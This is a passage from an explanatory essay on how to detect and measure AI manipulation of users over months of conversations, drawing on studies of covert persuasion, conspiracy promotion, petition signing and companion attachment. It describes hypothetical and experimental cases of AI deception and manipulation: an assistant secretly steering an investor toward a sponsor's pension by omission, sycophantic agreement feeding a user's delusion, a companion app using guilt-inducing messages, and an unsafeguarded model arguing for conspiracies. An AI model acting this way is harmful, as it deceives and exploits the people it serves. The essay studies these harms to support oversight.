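Simulated users may also respond to emotional pressure differently from real people. Of all the strategies in CogManip, emotional blackmail was most strongly associated with the simulated user giving in. In Google DeepMind's experiments, real people changed less when the model appealed to guilt or fear. The two studies define and measure these tactics differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a simulated user with a written list of weaknesses may be easier to frighten than a person. Yue and colleagues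 acknowledge that simulated users may lack people's emotional swings and more complex ways of resisting. A simulated user also has no friends or job, so these tests can't show effects on either, and by the fourth turn the relationship has barely begun.

### Why most alarms can be false

If an operator scanned every conversation for severe reality distortion potential, even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms, because so few conversations have it.

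Suppose the detector catches 90% of the severe conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. At a prevalence of 0.076%, 100,000 conversations include 76 severe ones, and the detector catches about 68 of them. It also wrongly flags about 999 of the remaining 99,924, so only 68 of its 1,067 flags, or about 6%, are correct. To make half of the flags correct, the operator would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.07%.

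The result depends heavily on where the detector looks. With the same error rates, the share of correct flags would be as follows.

| Conversations scanned | Share with the problem | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations, severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 6% |
| Relationships and lifestyle, any moderate or severe potential | 8% | 89% |
| Users whose families have complained (made-up figure) | 20% | 96% |

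An assessor who investigates a complaint is therefore much better placed than an operator who scans everyone. But the complaint has to come from a source other than the detector, or the assessor would be counting the same evidence twice. Even a correct flag shows only that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, not that anyone manipulated the user.

Long relationships make the problem worse. At a false-flag rate of 1%, someone with 300 harmless conversations could expect about three false flags and would have a 95% chance of at least one. A single flag in half a year is therefore no reason for suspicion. If the detector flagged 200 of the inventor's 300 conversations, chance couldn't explain it, but the detector could still be repeating the same mistake, such as classifying his technical vocabulary as grandiose every time he uses it.

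The 1% false alarm rate is an assumption and doesn't describe the classifier that Sharma and colleagues used. Theirs must have a much lower rate for severe cases, because it rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe. But if it wrongly gave that rating to 4 in every 10,000 conversations, more than half of the severe ratings in the study would be mistakes. The published agreement within one level of severity can't rule this out.

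### What a record of the whole relationship would add

Sharma and colleagues recommend that future studies follow users over several sessions and interview them. Linking a user's conversations would reveal some things that separate conversations can't.

Comparing answers over time can reveal omissions. Suppose that in the second month the investor asks about pensions and the assistant compares five providers. After the operator adds the secret instruction in the fourth month, the assistant answers the same question by accurately describing only one. A reviewer who read either answer alone would find nothing wrong, but the drop from five providers to one is obvious when the answers are side by side.

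A linked record also lets an assessor compare users with themselves. If the inventor always wrote dramatically, even about minor matters like his printer, dramatic messages about his colleagues mean less. If he considered innocent explanations in most of his early conversations and in almost none of the later ones, the change is worth explaining, even if no single conversation rates higher than "mild". When a user comes back three days later and says they regret following some advice, the assessor can connect the regret to the advice.

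Even a complete record leaves out what the user did with other chatbots and anything they didn't mention. The companion user's transcripts may contain every sad message and still not show whether she went out that evening. They also don't show what her life would have been like without the app.

Following one person's conversations for months means giving up much of the privacy protection that users now have. A remark about an illness in March, an employer's name in May and a friend's wedding in June could together identify someone whom no single conversation would. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations and summarises each group, so that researchers can study patterns without publishing anyone's messages. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations with a thumbs up or down to study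 changes over a year.

The record contains information about other people too, such as the inventor's colleagues, who never agreed to have a chatbot company store his accusations against them. It would also help a manipulator, because an operator could learn which stories moved the donor from the same file an assessor reads, and use that to choose the next ones.

Deleting conversations early avoids these dangers but destroys evidence. By the time the inventor resigns, the conversations in which his suspicions began may be gone. As a compromise, operators could keep only a date and a few ratings for each conversation. This exposes less, but nobody could check the ratings against the text, and a list of someone's most vulnerable days is itself sensitive.

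It seems better to let users keep their own copies and decide whether to share them. The companion user could then show an assessor the conversations from those evenings and withhold the rest, although a selection by either side can mislead. Researchers who rely on volunteers will also get an unusual group, as Mehta and colleagues did when they recruited many participants from a support group.

Some of the most useful records contain no private messages. An operator can log every version of its instructions, the model it used and the date of each change. In the investor's case, that log alone would reveal the secret instruction and the day it took effect.

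## What experiments on users show about change over time

An operator's log can show what the operator told the assistant to do to the investor, but not whether the instructions worked. To measure their effect, researchers have to compare people who received the influence with similar people who didn't. For a long relationship, the comparison has to run for weeks or months.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

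Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, made such a comparison by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds. Kalla registered his plans for the study in advance.

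Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about a thirtieth of the typical spread in people's views. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument made a difference of 1 percentage point and the open conversation made a difference of 21. If the groups were about the same size, each had roughly 1,050 people, which is too few to easily distinguish an effect of 0.034 from zero.

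Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. A few days earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the outside world. The experiment supports him on at least one policy, and it is good evidence that months of hidden influence need not add up to a large change.

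The result depends on how often people raised the topic, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day. But the investor asked about pensions, so the investor was paying attention to the subject on which the assistant was trying to influence them.

Covert argument may also be weaker each time it occurs, because a chatbot that has to avoid being noticed can't press its case very hard. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that about 61% of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot was free to promote it, but only 40.7% did when the chatbot was told to hide its intent to persuade.

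A covert chatbot also has less room for evidence, because it has to fit its argument into an answer about something else. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, with replies of about 294 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A covert chatbot may lose the same advantage.

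The investor's assistant is less restricted. It hides its sponsor but recommends the pension openly, as the chatbot did in the more effective version of the shopping experiment.

Kalla tested people's attitudes to a policy in conversations where the chatbot disagreed with them. He didn't test whether people became attached to the chatbot, saw themselves differently or made personal commitments. In the inventor's case, the assistant agreed with him, and the sycophancy experiments found that even brief agreement made people more certain. The companion user's app affects how she feels about spending an evening without it, which has little in common with an opinion on economic policy.

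These numbers don't measure manipulation either, because good reasons can have a large effect and a manipulative message can have none. The covert chatbot would count as manipulative on the hidden influence view, yet it moved people about a tenth as far as the open one. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that people often conflate persuasion with manipulation.

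### False beliefs and corrections

An AI system can move people about equally far towards a false belief and away from it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

The first of four experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. An assessor who knew only that someone's belief had moved by 13 points could not tell whether the AI had informed or misled the person.

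Ordinary GPT-4o was about as effective at arguing for the theories as against them. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of the theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

Accuracy didn't remove the problem completely, since a model can still cherry-pick true claims. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations in which the model's claims were most accurate. When the model argued for the theory, belief in it still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. This is relevant to the investor, whose assistant said nothing false.

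The changes were easy to reverse. Right after the conversation promoting the theory, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, then rose to 99% and fell to 10%.

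Someone whose view shifts that far twice in one session probably didn't hold it very firmly. The inventor has had 300 conversations about his theory, told other people about it and given up his job. A correction that works within minutes on someone undecided may have very little effect on him.

A long relationship with an AI could make users easier or harder to influence. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their views more, in either direction, but that frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Both trust and experience can grow over half a year. These findings compare different people, so they don't show how one person changes over time.

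In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most 8.8 points with any of the four models tested, even though three of them raised belief substantially. Believing something privately is different from saying it publicly, so an assessor has to look at what people do as well as what they think.

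### From changed minds to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

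The conversations lasted seven minutes on average across two experiments with 14,779 people. They raised the proportion of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave about 8p more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. These are real but small commitments, like the staked bonuses in Google DeepMind's experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects would extend to behaviour that demands more of people.

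The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their opinion of the petition, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Its effect on signing was 16.2 points, compared with 20.6 for "commitment escalation" and 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine all the strategies.

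The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These figures compare groups, so a person who changes their mind may still be more likely to act. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to explain.

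In the same experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already had. This result matters more for the inventor, who believed his theory before the assistant agreed with it. If his messages show him equally sure of it in January and June, the assistant may still have helped lead him to act on it by resigning. The donor, who gave 1% before asking for arguments, may also have needed prompting more than convincing.

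### How long the effects last

Part of the effect of one conversation can last for weeks. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the shift in UK participants' views remained a month after they had discussed a political issue with GPT-4o. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that about one third of the effect persisted among American voters. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found that shifts in moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, compared with a control condition that tracked how ratings drift on their own.

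If the change in the donor's opinions fades at the same rate, an assessor who interviews the donor a month after the last conversation will see less than half of what was present on the day of the pledge.

### When small shifts add up

A made-up example shows how the effects of repeated conversations could combine. Suppose each conversation moves a user's belief by one point, and 90% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The total shift is 1 point after the first conversation, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third. It can't grow past 10 points, because at that level the user loses one point between conversations and regains it in the next.

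If each conversation adds *d* points and a share *r* of the accumulated shift remains by the next one, the total after *n* conversations is *d*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), and the ceiling is *d*/(1 − *r*). The following results are for *d* = 1.

| Share surviving to the next conversation | Ceiling in points | Conversations needed to get halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 |
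| 95% | 20 | 14 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 |

Raising retention from 90% to 99% multiplies the ceiling on the accumulated effect by ten, while doubling the effect of each conversation only doubles it.

When conversations are more frequent, less of each shift fades before the next one. If 39% of a shift remains after a month, the middle of the range that Hackenburg and colleagues found, and it fades at a constant rate, then about 97% remains after a day and 80% after a week. If each conversation moved the user by one point, the total shift would level off at about 32 points with daily conversations and about 5 with weekly ones.

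The model also helps answer the objection that Kalla's eight-week experiment was too short, because it suggests that years of the same treatment would add very little. Suppose the policy came up once a week and people forgot at the rate just described. Each covert argument would then have moved them by about 0.008 standard deviations, and the total would level off at about 0.041. People would have reached more than four fifths of that level after eight weeks.

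That conclusion assumes that people forget at a constant rate. If they instead lose 60% of each shift by the next day and keep the other 40% permanently, the shifts add up until they reach the end of the scale, and 100 one-point conversations leave a shift of 40 points. The effect of each conversation may also change. Users may stop responding to arguments they have heard before, or come to trust the assistant more and respond more strongly.

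A commitment can also preserve an effect that would otherwise fade. Suppose the inventor resigns once his belief has risen by 8 points. With 90% retention he reaches that level in the 16th conversation, but with 80% he never does. After he resigns, his belief may fade back to where it began, but he will still have lost his job. Anyone assessing the resignation should therefore estimate how much the assistant had raised his belief by that day, even if little of the increase remains.

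### Weeks and months with a chatbot

Attachment may not fade the way a political opinion does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials that followed people over repeated conversations. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity, using what are called steering vectors, to control how strongly the AI sought an emotional bond with the user.

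Attachment was highest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking, and a very relationship-seeking AI put people off. With repeated use, the relationship-seeking AI lost some of its appeal, while people warmed to a version that avoided forming a relationship. Yet the relationship-seeking AI increased people's distress at separation and their wish for future companionship, even as they felt less understood by it.

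This is the best evidence here on the companion user's case, because it suggests that people can become more dependent on an app while enjoying it less. She might like the app less in June than in January and still find it harder to leave. But distress at separation doesn't prove that the app manipulated her.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

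With about 90 people in each group, such a trial would probably miss effects smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, unless it made good use of earlier measurements. The trial still counts against the idea that a few weeks with a companion usually cause great harm. Participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with people. These traits were not randomly assigned, so the associations may only show which sort of person reports an effect.

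Researchers can also ask people to stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared people who gave up AI with a control group. Those who gave it up became less lonely and socialized more. Loneliness fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the size of the drop did not depend on how much time people usually spent with AI each day.

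The researchers suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. If so, an assessor would have to consider the length of a relationship separately from the hours spent on it. But an experiment can't randomly assign people three-year-old accounts, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways. The result also doesn't imply that the AI manipulated anyone, because any absorbing pastime can take time people would otherwise spend with friends.

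These findings are compatible with those of the 21-day trial, because that trial gave people a new activity for three weeks, while the deactivation study took away an established one.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has the longest follow-up. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being.

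This study is weaker evidence about causes than a trial, because people chose how much to use the app. Someone who falls ill might see friends less, talk to a companion more and feel worse, all because of the illness. Also, 63% of the participants dropped out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections rely on assumptions about the people who left. The results held when the researchers excluded the 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots.

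### A study that would answer the question

Researchers could test how an app like the companion user's affects people by randomly assigning new users to spend six months with the app as it is, the same app without expressions of sadness, or a neutral assistant. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the sad messages, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of the companion as a whole.

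Participants would answer the same questions before the study, monthly during it, and six months after it ended. The questions should cover attachment, loneliness, trust in their own judgement, and commitments such as subscriptions and cancelled plans. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week experiment by OpenAI and MIT, gives an idea of what is feasible. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, and the researchers measured emotional dependence separately from problematic use.

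Self-reports aren't enough, because the app may change the standards by which people judge themselves. A friend could report each month how often the two of them had met and whether the participant seemed different. Payment records and calendars would show some commitments without relying on anyone's memory. The researchers should also ask participants about other chatbots they use, because someone assigned to the neutral assistant might also be using a companion.

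The study would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in a simple comparison, and about 13,600 to detect a difference as small as Kalla's. If only 37% of participants stayed to the end, as with the Character.AI users, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,200 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1.

Even then, an average could hide a rare harm. If the app seriously isolated one user in 500, a group of 1,570 would contain about three such people, so the researchers would need to look at the worst outcomes individually.

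A variation of this experiment could provide evidence about a single user, which a comparison between two groups of strangers does not. On evenings when the companion user was due to see her friends, the app could choose at random between a sad message and a plain goodbye. After half a year, an assessor could compare how often she went out after each. The result would be rough, because there would be only about 26 such evenings, and guilt from one week might carry over to the next.

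### Ethical limits

Researchers can't study hidden influence if they tell participants everything in advance, but they can ask participants to agree that the chatbot may try to influence them in undisclosed ways, and explain the details afterwards. That warning might weaken the influence, as warnings did in the disclosure experiments.

Experimenting on users without any consent is much harder to defend. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran covert AI agents on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and later discontinued the experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics in that experiment.

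Debriefing participants may not repair the damage. Costello and colleagues could correct a false belief within minutes, and they avoided having anyone publish posts supporting conspiracy theories. But nobody could restore a friendship that a participant had neglected for six months because a researcher's chatbot made her feel guilty. A long study would need regular checks on participants, rules for stopping early, and consent from the friends who report on them. It would also have to exclude people at particular risk, such as those with a history of delusions, even though assessors may need evidence about them most.

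An experiment that removes a suspected harm is easier to justify than one that adds it, because no participant faces more pressure than before the study. The operator of the companion app could, with its existing users' consent, switch off the sad messages for a random half of them and ask both halves how often they saw their friends.
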